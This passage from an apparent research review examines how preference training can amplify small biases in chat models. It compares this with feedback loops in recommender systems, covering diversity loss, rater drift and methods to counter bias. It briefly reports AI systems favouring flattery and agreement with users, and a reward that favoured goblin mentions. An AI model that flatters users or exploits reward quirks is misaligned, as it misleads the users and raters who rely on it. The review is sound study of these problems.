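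The loss of diversity is in meaning more than in wording. On story prompts, the Think model's variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked only for repeated phrases would have concluded that the model had become more diverse. Turning off the model's written reasoning made its answers less accurate but did not restore their variety.

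These are successive stages of one training process, so they can't show what repeated rounds of preference training would do. But they suggest that a new model can inherit a lack of diversity from SFT examples, just as it can inherit a tendency to use lists or mention goblins.

### Lost errors and models that vary too much

Some of the diversity that disappears consists of wrong answers, so losing it does no harm. A base model that solves a sum correctly half the time gives many different wrong answers, and a better model gives fewer. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity again among only the correct answers. The share of the decline that remained was 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions, 57 to 64 percent on mathematics, and 38 percent on one programming test. On another programming test it was less than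 10 percent, so nearly all the diversity lost on that test came from wrong answers.

Less variety among correct answers is still a disadvantage. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one. On school mathematics problems, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model was already right 93 percent of the time. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, taking the most frequent answer made every model less accurate. Stories and contested moral questions have no answer key, so this method can't separate useful variety from error in them. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the Think line lost 78 percent of the base model's diversity.

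Skobelev and colleagues question whether models are generally too uniform. They compare models with people by the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. If people split 60:40 on a survey question, two of their answers match 52 percent of the time. Two answers from a model that splits 90:10 match 82 percent of the time, which is 1.6 times as often. The model is too uniform if this ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

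They tested four small instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen, on three large opinion surveys. Three were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to the human level. When writing computer programs, both Gemma models were again too uniform, but both Qwen models produced more varied programs than people did.

This is good evidence that not every chat model is too uniform on every task. It is weaker evidence that preference training doesn't reduce diversity, because the study has no measurements from before that training. The programming comparison may also overstate the models' useful variety. The human programs had all passed the tests for their problem, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the models' extra variety could come from wrong solutions.

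Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on human answers. After roughly 3,000 survey examples, the median ratio for every model on every survey was within 10 percent of the human level. The programs also moved towards the human level, some from above and some from below. Fine-tuning on too little data could reduce diversity. The one model that had started close to the human level on the surveys first became more uniform, reaching a ratio of 2.2 on one of them, before further examples brought it back.

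## Feedback loops in recommender systems

Long before chat models, researchers worried that recommender systems would narrow what people see. A recommender system shows each user the items from a catalogue, such as films, songs or posts, that it predicts they will like. Users click on some, and developers train the next version on the clicks. As in preference training, the system is trained on people's choices among its own outputs. In simulations, small advantages often grow through this loop. Studies of real platforms have found much less growth, though they have mostly looked for it in political content.

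### How two equally good songs drift apart

Clicks are an imperfect record of taste because users can't click on items they never see. A song without clicks may be bad, or the system may not have shown it to anyone. This is called exposure bias. Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend a few popular items very often, even to users who don't care for them, while most of the catalogue goes unseen. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes how such biases reinforce each other, as skewed recommendations produce skewed clicks, which skew the next recommendations.

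Suppose people click on each of two songs half the time they see it. The system shows each song to ten people, and by chance song A gets six clicks and song B gets four. From then on, it recommends only the song with more total clicks. After another 1,000 listeners, A has about 506 clicks and B still has four, although nobody prefers A.

Dividing clicks by displays solves only part of the problem. A's click rate is now about 50 percent and B's is still 40 percent, so the system keeps recommending A. If A had started with seven clicks and B with six, further displays would have pulled A's rate down towards 50 percent, and the system would have recommended B again. The system corrects overestimates, but it can't correct an underestimate if it collects no new data on the song.

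A gentler rule shows each song in proportion to its clicks. On average, A then keeps its accidental 60:40 lead. In a single run, its share usually settles between 45 and 75 percent, with no tendency to return to 50.

The lead grows if the rule favours the leader more strongly. Suppose the odds of showing A are the square of its odds in the latest clicks, and the system retrains on those clicks alone. A's share of displays is 69 percent in the next round, then 84, 96 and 99.8 percent, so even unbiased users end up with only one of the songs. Squaring the odds doubles the log-odds every round, whereas preference training with a moving reference adds a constant amount.

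### Simulations of the loop

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) tested what retraining does when tastes stay fixed. At each step, 100 simulated users each picked one item, based on how much they expected to like it and how high the system had ranked it. Ten new items arrived at every step. The simulations covered four common kinds of recommender, one that ranked items at random, and an ideal one that knew every user's tastes. The results are averages over ten simulated worlds.

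In one condition, they trained each recommender once, after 50 steps. In the other, they retrained it at every step after the tenth. They then paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much the two users' choices overlapped.

When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above its level under ideal recommendations and then returned to it. With repeated training, it rose above that level for every recommender except the random one, and it kept rising without any benefit to users. The users who benefited least generally had the most overlap with their neighbours. The comparison is imperfect because the repeatedly trained systems also started recommending earlier, but it is still good evidence that retraining can narrow people's choices even if their tastes never change.

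Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from about a million real ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, made a list of recommendations for every user and added films from the list to the user's record, with films near the top more likely to be added. The average popularity of the recommended films rose with all three methods they tried. As the lists concentrated on popular films, they covered less of the catalogue. Men had supplied three quarters of the original ratings, and women's records drifted towards the overall pattern of tastes, while men's moved slightly away from it.

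The researchers also give a formula for the drift. Suppose recommended films are more popular than the films in the data by an amount θ, and K new ratings join N existing ones. The average popularity in the data then rises by

Kθ / (N + K)

If there are a tenth as many new ratings as old ones, the rise is one eleventh of θ. A large store of old ratings therefore slows the drift, but the drift continues as long as recommended films remain more popular than average.

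Mansoury and colleagues conclude that even a small bias could grow greatly. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the film ratings they started with were already heavily concentrated on a few hits. The simulated users also accepted films based only on their position in the list, so they never turned down a hit they would have disliked.

Other simulations let recommendations change users' tastes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, treat a user's interest in an item as the log-odds of a click. For a typical self-reinforcing item, each click raises this interest by a small step, and each display without a click lowers it by the same amount. If a user starts by clicking on such an item 55 percent of the time, interest tends to rise, which makes further clicks more likely. With a step of 0.01, the largest in their simulation,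 and ignoring chance, the click rate reaches 60 percent after about 140 displays and 90 percent after about 520.

Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders, each showing five items from a catalogue of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. Interests drifted towards extremes under all five, even the one that chose at random, though drift was by far the slowest there. The other four soon narrowed their recommendations to five items. Better predictions sped up the drift, which was faster under a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly than under two that had to explore to learn them.

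A growing catalogue reduced drift in the recommenders that explored. One of them, which always tried new items first, almost stopped drifting when about 500 items joined the catalogue over 10,000 steps. Another, which explored less, still drifted at that rate but stopped when 50,000 joined. No rate between these two was tested. The recommenders that knew exactly what the interests were, or how they drifted, never stopped drifting.

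In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) studied matrix factorisation, a common method that describes users and items by the same small set of features. They assume that users click slightly more often than the system predicts on items it expects them to like, and slightly less often on the others. The system then raises its estimates for the liked items, but users exceed the new predictions too. Under mild conditions, the estimates stop changing only at complete indifference to every item, and even the slightest preference moves the system away from that state.

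In simulations with 100,000 items and users based on film and song ratings, predicted click rates moved towards 100 percent for liked items and zero for the rest. Even when a type of problematic content made up only 0.1 percent of the catalogue, a user who initially leaned towards it saw more and more of it. These results depend on the assumption that users keep exceeding the predictions. If tastes were fixed, the predictions could settle at the true click rates.

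### An experiment with parallel music markets

Real people can also turn small early differences into large ones. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the Music Lab experiment, in which 14,341 participants used a website built for the study. They could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

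Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, so their downloads measured each song's quality, or at least its appeal to this audience. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so that they could compare eight runs of the same market.

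In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among participants who chose independently. They were also less predictable, since a song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The best songs still never did very badly, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and colleagues ran their music download experiment twice. The first time, songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, participants who could see download counts got a single list with the most downloaded songs at the top. The songs' success became more unequal and less predictable. The researchers attribute this to a stronger signal about what others had chosen. But the list also changed which songs people came across first, so exposure bias may explain some of the effect.

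*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed them an inverted ranking of the songs' true popularity. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

Unpredictability distinguishes the effect of a lucky early lead from the growth of a rater bias. If everyone slightly preferred songs with a piano, piano songs would tend to gain in all eight worlds, whereas a lucky early lead favours a different song each time. An observer who could see only one world would have trouble telling the two effects apart, and someone studying a single chat model or platform is usually in that position.

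### Field studies on real platforms

Most field studies are about politics, especially whether YouTube leads viewers towards extreme videos. Early audits used bots that clicked on recommendations, and several found that these became more partisan. But studies of real viewing records found that people did not watch more extreme videos as a session went on, and often reached such videos from other websites. Neither method shows what the same person would have watched without the recommendations.

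Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in an experiment, reported in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took viewing histories from 125 real users, most of them heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real user had chosen. The other three each followed YouTube's suggestions by a different rule, taking the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage.

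On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had. The difference was small for people who watched centrist channels and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. It did not change over the 60 videos, so there was no sign of a gradual shift towards extremes. The researchers found no consistent effect on the popularity of the videos watched.

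They also tested how quickly YouTube adapts to a change in viewing. After bots switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions practically disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, whether the bots had previously watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. The homepage adapted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

These results apply to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce harmful recommendations, so they don't rule out stronger effects before then. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which left little time for YouTube to retrain on changed behaviour.

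Recommendations that change what people watch may not change what they believe. Chaney and Stewart, who worked on the 2017 simulation, later helped test this with real viewers. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the last video, while for others the recommendations were evenly split between the two sides.

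The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. If people chose at random, having more videos from one side available would produce a shift of about 12 points. Most measures of political attitudes did not change detectably. The exceptions, both in the same experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fourth experiment, which showed some participants increasingly extreme videos, also did not detect a substantial effect. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, so the experiments can't show what years of viewing would do.

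During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced consenting users' usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with posts in chronological order. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms but saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess, describes the effect on political attitudes as nil. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, had the same result.

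*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, the researchers used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes in the feeds of 1,256 people on X, and changed where those posts appeared. This altered participants' feelings towards the opposing party. The treatment targeted particular content, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once, some of which may offset each other. The experiment shows that ranking can influence attitudes, but not that a recommender would drift towards hostile posts without intervention.

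Kalimeris and colleagues ran the most direct field test of a feedback loop, on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users who had seen borderline nudity in more than a quarter of their videos over a week. They cut the scores of such videos by 90 percent for about 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a group of the same size. The gap in exposure between the groups widened over three weeks, as a feedback loop would cause it to. The treated users also interacted with content up to 2 percent more, so the original system had apparently been showing them more of these videos than suited them. However, the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's tastes had changed, and cutting the scores would have reduced exposure even without a loop.

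### Why simulations find more amplification

Much of the disagreement comes from what the simulations assume about users.

| Simulation | Users' tastes | How users choose |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Fixed | By expected enjoyment and rank |
| Mansoury and colleagues | Not modelled separately | By rank alone |
| Jiang and colleagues | Shift after each display | By current interest |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | Run ahead of the system's predictions | By current interest |

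*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) showed how much these assumptions can matter. It simulated 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right, with the extreme topics appealing strongly to only a few users. The system recommended what similar users had watched. When users picked from the recommendations at random, as audit bots often do, extreme items became more common. For users who started with one far-right video, the share of far-right videos in their recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 percent over 20 steps.

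When users chose according to their own tastes, the effect reversed. On average, they watched extreme content less than they would have if they had chosen from the whole catalogue without a recommender. Most people passed over the extreme items, so the system learned to recommend them less. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tried only one set of parameters, so they present this as a possible explanation of the conflicting evidence. Their result does establish that the same recommender can appear to amplify or suppress a topic, depending on how users respond.

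Real users also find videos and news in other ways, such as through searches, subscriptions and other websites. These sources work rather like reference data in preference training, because they bring in choices the recommender did not shape. Platforms also intervene when a trend becomes embarrassing, as YouTube did in 2019. Most simulations leave out both the other sources and the interventions.

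But field experiments can also miss amplification. If researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, everyone else's clicks still train the shared model, and creators still make videos for the usual audience. Any effect of the loop on the whole platform reaches the treated and untreated groups alike, so comparing them can't reveal it. Most field studies also measured partisanship or attitudes, whereas Chaney and colleagues found growing overlap between users' choices. A platform could steer millions of people towards the same few hits without making anyone more extreme. The popularity test by Hosseinmardi and colleagues is some evidence against this, but it covered individual viewing sessions, not successive versions of the recommender.

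### Comparison with preference training

Neither the alarming simulations nor the reassuring field studies apply directly to chat models. In the simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, users kept extreme content in check by choosing something else from 20 recommendations. Chat model users usually get one answer to a question. Raters choose between answers, but if both contain a list, they can't choose an answer without one.

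Pairwise comparisons, however, remove the most obvious form of exposure bias, because the rater sees both options side by side. Even if the policy writes lists 90 percent of the time, an unbiased rater who compares lists with equally good plain answers will pick the list in half of the pairs. A reward model trained on enough of these pairs would therefore give the two styles the same score, whereas two equally good songs on a recommendation platform can become unequally popular even if nobody prefers either.

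This protection disappears when developers count thumbs-up ratings without adjusting for how often each style appears. It is also incomplete in curation, where an unbiased choice between two styles preserves their current shares on average, including any lead that one gained by chance. And just as listeners can't revive a song they never hear, raters can't bring back plain answers if a policy stops producing them altogether.

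The two kinds of loop also differ in what keeps them growing. In the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, amplification continues because users' tastes keep shifting before the system's estimates catch up. Preference training with a moving reference can continue to amplify a taste that stays constant. With a fixed reference, preference training is more like a recommender that estimates constant tastes.

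A recommender can also only choose among items that exist. If viewers slightly prefer longer videos, it can at most recommend the longest ones in the catalogue. A chat model isn't limited this way, and the self-rewarding model's answers kept getting longer. Catalogues can change in the long run, though. Chaney and colleagues note that Netflix and Amazon produce new content based on data about what their customers watch.

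Recommenders usually respond to feedback faster than preference-trained chat models, which can speed up both a feedback loop and its correction. YouTube's sidebar adapted within about 30 videos because its suggestions depend heavily on recent viewing. A chat model's habit can pass to later models, as the mentions of goblins apparently did, but training in separate rounds gives developers a chance to test each version before releasing it.

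Who is affected depends most on personalisation. If some people always want lists and others never do, a recommender that learns each person's taste can satisfy both groups, whereas a single chat policy moves towards the majority's taste for everyone. But personalisation can also let one person's slight leaning grow, because other people's choices don't balance it.

Chat products are now partly personalised through memory and selectable styles, so they may develop both problems. Developers are also building recommenders on models that can generate content. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) warns that such systems could make filter bubbles worse, but also predicts that they will offer new ways to counter these bubbles.

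## When exposure to a model changes its raters

The calculations so far mostly kept the raters' taste constant. But people who read a chat model's answers every day may come to like how it writes, just as some simulations of recommender systems assume that a click strengthens an interest. New comparisons would then record a taste the model had helped to form. This can make a slight bias grow faster, but it can also wipe the bias out, because people get used to whatever they see most often.

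### Tastes that drift towards the model

Wei and colleagues add this kind of drift to the curation loop, in which each model trains on the outputs that people picked from the last one. They describe every output x by a set of features φ(x), such as its topic or tone, and the raters' taste by a matching set of numbers u, which record how much they like each feature. The reward for an output is

R(x) = τ × (u · φ(x))

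The product u · φ(x) is large when an output has the features that raters like, and τ sets how strongly this affects their choices. Each round has two steps. In the first, developers train the new model on a mixture of reference data and picked outputs:

p_new(x) = f × p_ref(x) + (1 − f) × p(x) × H(x)

Here p(x) is the old model's probability of producing x, f is the share of reference data, and H(x) is how many times more common x is among the picked outputs than among all outputs. In the second step, the raters' taste moves a fraction d of the way towards the new model's average output:

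u_new = (1 − d) × u + d × (average of φ under p_new)

This drift favours what is common, even if raters started out preferring something rare. Suppose lists appear in 10 percent of answers and raters prefer them 55:45. If lists and plain answers are two separate features and τ is 1, the second equation gives the reward gap b in favour of lists as

b_new = (1 − d) × b + d × (2q_new − 1)

where q_new is the new share of lists. As long as that share is well below half, the last term is negative and raters lose their liking for lists. With d at 0.1 and raters picking from pairs, lists never get past about 11.5 percent. After three rounds, raters choose the plain answer in 52 percent of mixed pairs, and lists then die out.

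The outcome is different if training changes the model faster than the model changes its raters. With a moving reference policy and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the share of lists reaches 45 percent in the first round, when the raters' taste has hardly moved, and 82 percent in the second. The drift in taste now favours lists. After the third round, raters choose lists in 57 percent of mixed pairs, and that figure keeps rising towards 73 percent, the maximum for τ = 1 in this example.

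### Head starts and reference data

Without reference data, the loop again stops only when all outputs the model still produces have the same reward. It can stop at any single option, with the model producing only that option and raters preferring it. Wei and colleagues prove that an option takes over if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the raters' taste.

For options with no features in common, the proof requires that the eventual winner already make up more than 87.5 percent of the output, and an even larger share if taste has only a weak effect on choices. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a trait that starts at 10 percent, although such a trait may still take over.

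With enough reference data, there is one stable outcome wherever the loop starts. The proof guarantees this when

(1 − f) × (L_p + 2L_u) < 1

where L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_u = 2τe^(4τ). These two numbers limit how much a change in the model, or in the raters' taste, can alter the next set of picked outputs. With τ at 0.2, which keeps a taste for one of two separate options to about 55:45, reference data must make up about 92 percent of the training set. With τ at 1, it must make up 99.7 percent. The condition is the same however fast tastes drift.

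In practice, much less reference data was enough. Wei and colleagues trained an image generator for 20 rounds with simulated raters who began with a strong preference for one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. In each round, the generator made 10,000 pictures and the raters picked 5,000 for further training. When the raters initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 to over 95 percent, and the same happened with cats when they initially preferred cats. When real pictures made up 90 percent of the training data, the classes stayed nearly equal in both cases. With half real pictures, aeroplanes settled at around 50 percent. τ was 5 in these runs, a value at which the theorem would allow less than one picked output in ten billion.

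Results for text were similar but less smooth. GPT-2 generated news items in four categories, and sports, the category the simulated raters favoured, made up more than 90 percent of them within ten rounds. Even when trained only on evenly balanced reference data, GPT-2 produced an uneven mix, so it did not copy its training mixture as exactly as the theory assumes.

These experiments provide little evidence about slight tastes. With τ reduced to 1, the raters would still choose an aeroplane over another picture about 73 percent of the time at first, yet the classes stayed close to balanced. The equations predict that aeroplanes would take over within about six rounds, but the real generator changed far more slowly, perhaps because each round of training was brief.

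Aeroplanes also took over more slowly when the raters' taste drifted faster. The raters first adjusted to the mixed pictures they were seeing, which weakened their taste for aeroplanes. That taste recovered only as aeroplanes became common, so most of the growth in these runs came from the raters' initial taste.

### People who learned a model's bias

Simulated raters drift because their equations make them drift. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2024), Glickman and Sharot tested whether real people do too by passing a bias from people to a model and then to other people. Fifty participants each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

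The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgements, and it labelled 65 percent of new sets "more sad". Noise in the judgements explains much of this exaggeration, since participants had been right only 63 percent of the time. When the researchers used correct labels and switched just enough of them to create the same three-point bias, the classifier copied the bias without enlarging it. When they used random labels, 53 percent of them "more sad", it labelled every set "more sad". Similarly, a reward model that has learned from a 55:45 preference for lists will consistently score the list higher when two answers are equally good.

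Fifty new participants judged faces on their own and chose "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave a judgement, saw the classifier's and could then change their own. Their initial judgements in these trials, made before seeing the classifier's answer for that set, averaged 56.3 percent "more sad". Other groups saw judgements from people who had studied the original participants' answers, or received false information about the source of the judgements.

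| Source of the judgements | What participants were told | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Classifier | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 51.5% on average | no significant trend |

The classifier's stronger bias and the AI label each contributed to the shift. Participants also deferred more when they believed they were dealing with an AI. When the classifier disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for those who knew they were seeing another person's judgement.

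A similar shift occurred with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced images of white men 85 percent of the time. In an experiment with 100 people, participants chose which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the generated images and 38 percent afterwards. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly.

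The face experiment is good evidence for each link in the loop, but the researchers completed it only once, with different people at each stage. They did not train a second classifier on the third group's judgements, which were about twice as biased as the first group's. They also did not test whether the shift lasted. It might not have, since the original participants' bias shrank with practice, from 57 percent "more sad" in the first block to 52 percent in the rest.

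Judging faces also differs from rating responses because it has a correct answer. People who believe a system is accurate have a reason to learn from it, and in a related task with moving dots, an accurate program made participants more accurate. Raters have no such reason to start preferring lists because a chat model often uses them.

### Opinions and vocabulary

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a language-model assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant's side influenced both the posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and the writers' own answers to a later survey.

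*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for such shifts. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant spent less effort recalling their own ideas and more evaluating and extending its suggestions. A rater who compares two answers is likewise evaluating a model's ideas.

Exposure to a model can also move people away from their existing bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, character descriptions from GPT-3.5 that reinforced gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped, while descriptions that challenged the stereotypes reversed the bias.

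Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden, lasting drops in the variety of ideas in users' messages to ChatGPT after OpenAI released new GPT versions. This would happen if users absorbed the model's ideas, but a new version may also attract different users or change what people use it for.

Speech offers a cleaner test than writing because people can't paste a model's words into an unscripted conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as spontaneous. It estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, using other words whose popularity had previously followed the same path. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve", which early GPT models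 used especially often, appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most strongly, 28 became more common.

In an experiment by the same researchers, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other synonym 23 percent of the time. When they had to choose between the two words, they chose the chatbot's 63 percent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

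Since the researchers picked each participant's synonyms at random, the choice would have been about 50:50 without the game. One short session therefore created a preference stronger than 55:45. But this preference was about what to call an object, and people who say "mug" may not rate an answer higher for using the word.

A change in people's vocabulary alone could weaken a loop's main stabiliser, which is human-written reference data. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer an independent anchor for models, because models now influence it. In the earlier curation example, a 10 percent share of reference data kept lists at 28 percent of answers. If people started using lists themselves, and the share of lists in the reference data moved halfway towards the model's share, lists would settle at about 55 percent of answers.

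### Raters who grow tired

People may also turn against a model's habits, which would slow or reverse the loop. The best evidence for this comes from the same podcasts, where use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the last six months of data, ending in April 2026, its use was 15 percent below the estimate in science and technology episodes and 35 percent below in a sample from all categories.

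Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's models changed too, and later versions used the word less than people do when editing text. Lower exposure alone could explain a return to the old level of use, but speakers' use fell below that level, which points towards avoidance. Imitation of the newer models might also have contributed.

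Other words that the early models used heavily, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common than before. They never became as notorious as "delve", so people may tire mainly of habits they have learned to recognise. If so, fatigue would be more likely to limit goblins and emojis than to limit a slight tendency to agree with the user.

Voters on Chatbot Arena show a more general kind of fatigue. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), they judged unchanged models more harshly month after month for over a year. Individual voters increasingly rejected both answers from the same pairs of models, and new voters started with higher standards than earlier newcomers had. But when voters did choose between two answers, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of 2024 as at the start.

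This kind of fatigue would do little to stop a bias. If raters become equally strict about both answers, the change cancels out in the comparison. Lists then keep their advantage unless raters turn against lists in particular. Newcomers' higher standards also suggest that hiring new annotators isn't enough to get a fresh view, because they have probably used chatbots already.

Fatigue may also affect some measures and not others. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people, in which researchers varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, people's enjoyment of the model became less closely tied to their desire to keep using it, and there were signs that the desire persisted. Raters who compare answers might therefore stop favouring a trait that still increases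 daily use. Daily use was one of the measures on which the flattering GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's tests.

The trials also found that a moderately relationship-seeking model appealed most. Such a trait could therefore stop growing even if raters don't tire of it, just as answers stop getting longer once raters find them too long.

No published study appears to have followed the same raters while a model was repeatedly trained on their choices. The Arena study comes closest because it tracks individual voters, but it measures their overall standards and compares models that did not change. To show whether the model had changed its raters, the direct test described earlier would also need a comparison group of people who had not used the model, and such people are becoming hard to find.

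## Ways to stop a bias from growing

Developers may struggle to find raters who have never used a chatbot, but they can change what raters judge, correct the reward model, and check each policy before it influences the next one. Researchers have tested few of these methods over several rounds of training, and most of the methods work only on a trait that someone has already identified.

### Changing how people rate

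Raters may give less weight to style if they score separate qualities instead of picking a favourite. Two of the data sets that Zhang and colleagues examined can be roughly compared because GPT-4 judged both. In AlpacaEval, it chose the better answer directly, and the preferred answers were 36 percent longer than the rejected ones. In UltraFeedback, it scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and the answer with the higher average won. The preferred answers in that set were only 13 percent longer. The two sets contain different prompts and answers, so the scoring method may not explain the whole gap. Scoring qualities separately takes raters longer, and a rater who finds bold text helpful can still reward it under helpfulness.

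If raters favour answers that agree with the user partly because they share the user's mistake, having someone other than the prompt's author rate the answers should help. Suppose a rater who shares the mistake picks the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time, and other raters have no preference. The agreeing answer then wins 60 percent of the time when users rate answers to their own prompts, but 52 percent when strangers rate them and one in five shares the mistake. With β at 0.1, a policy that starts out agreeing in 10 percent of its answers would end up agreeing in 86 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second.

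Shapira and colleagues conjecture that separate raters would help, but they did not test this. Separate raters would not help with a mistake that nearly everyone makes, or with agreement that raters like because it sounds kind. They may also know less about what the user needed.

A rater's taste can also change with working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that people who label distressing material under strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. It proposes an audit with 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases. The auditor samples at least five answers to each prompt and measures, for example, how early the answers validate the user's feelings and how often they move on to practical help. The suspected bias should appear mainly on the distressing prompts, unlike a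 generally warm style, which should appear on all 200.

The audit has no results yet. Its planned pilot compares three training stages of one open model, and even a clear difference between them would not establish that the raters' state caused it. Establishing that would take controlled experiments or records of who rated what and when, which developers seldom release. The paper also describes a more general problem with existing checks. Developers usually test a reward model on ratings they held back from training, so if the same raters supplied those ratings, a reward model that has learned their bias will pass the test.

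### Replacing the raters

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on written rules or model oversight, since the learned bias toward agreement starts with people. But model raters are biased too, and the chatbot judges described earlier favored flattery more than people did. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and found that they inherit value biases from the language models they start from. Changing the raters would not remove these biases.

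A bias can also pass from one model to another without any human rater. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives Tulu 3 as a case where this could happen, because GPT-4o wrote some of Tulu 3's SFT answers and also rated new answers for Tulu 3's preference training.

Written principles make the intended standard explicit, but a model still has to apply them. OpenAI's reward for a playful personality had a clear purpose, but it still favored responses that mentioned goblins.

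Tasks with checkable answers come closest to removing the raters' taste from the reward. A program that passes its tests earns the same reward whether or not its explanation uses bold text. If such a reward favours the wrong answers, Shapira and colleagues would treat this as a fault in the specification. However, no test can check most advice or stories. Checklists extend the approach to open questions, but they can introduce a new bias. For example, longer answers have satisfied more of the items.

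### Splitting the reward in two

One way to remove biased ratings already in the data is to delete every pair in which an answer contains the trait. Zhang and colleagues did this for bold text and lists, which removed 57 percent of their comparisons. The resulting reward model was nearly neutral on both traits but worse at identifying good answers.

They had more success with a reward model that gives each answer two scores, one for quality (Q) and one for formatting (F). Training fits the sum of the two scores to the raters' choices, so the model can still explain why a bold answer won. It also minimises an extra term:

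|corr(Q, count)| − corr(F, count)

Here "count" is the number of bold words or list items in the answer, and "corr" is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term pushes the formatting score to follow the count closely and the quality score to be unrelated to it. Developers can then discard the formatting score.

The first two columns of the table give the percentage of matched pairs in which the formatted version scored higher, so 50 is neutral. The other columns give accuracy on the first version of RewardBench, excluding the pairs that formatting might have influenced.

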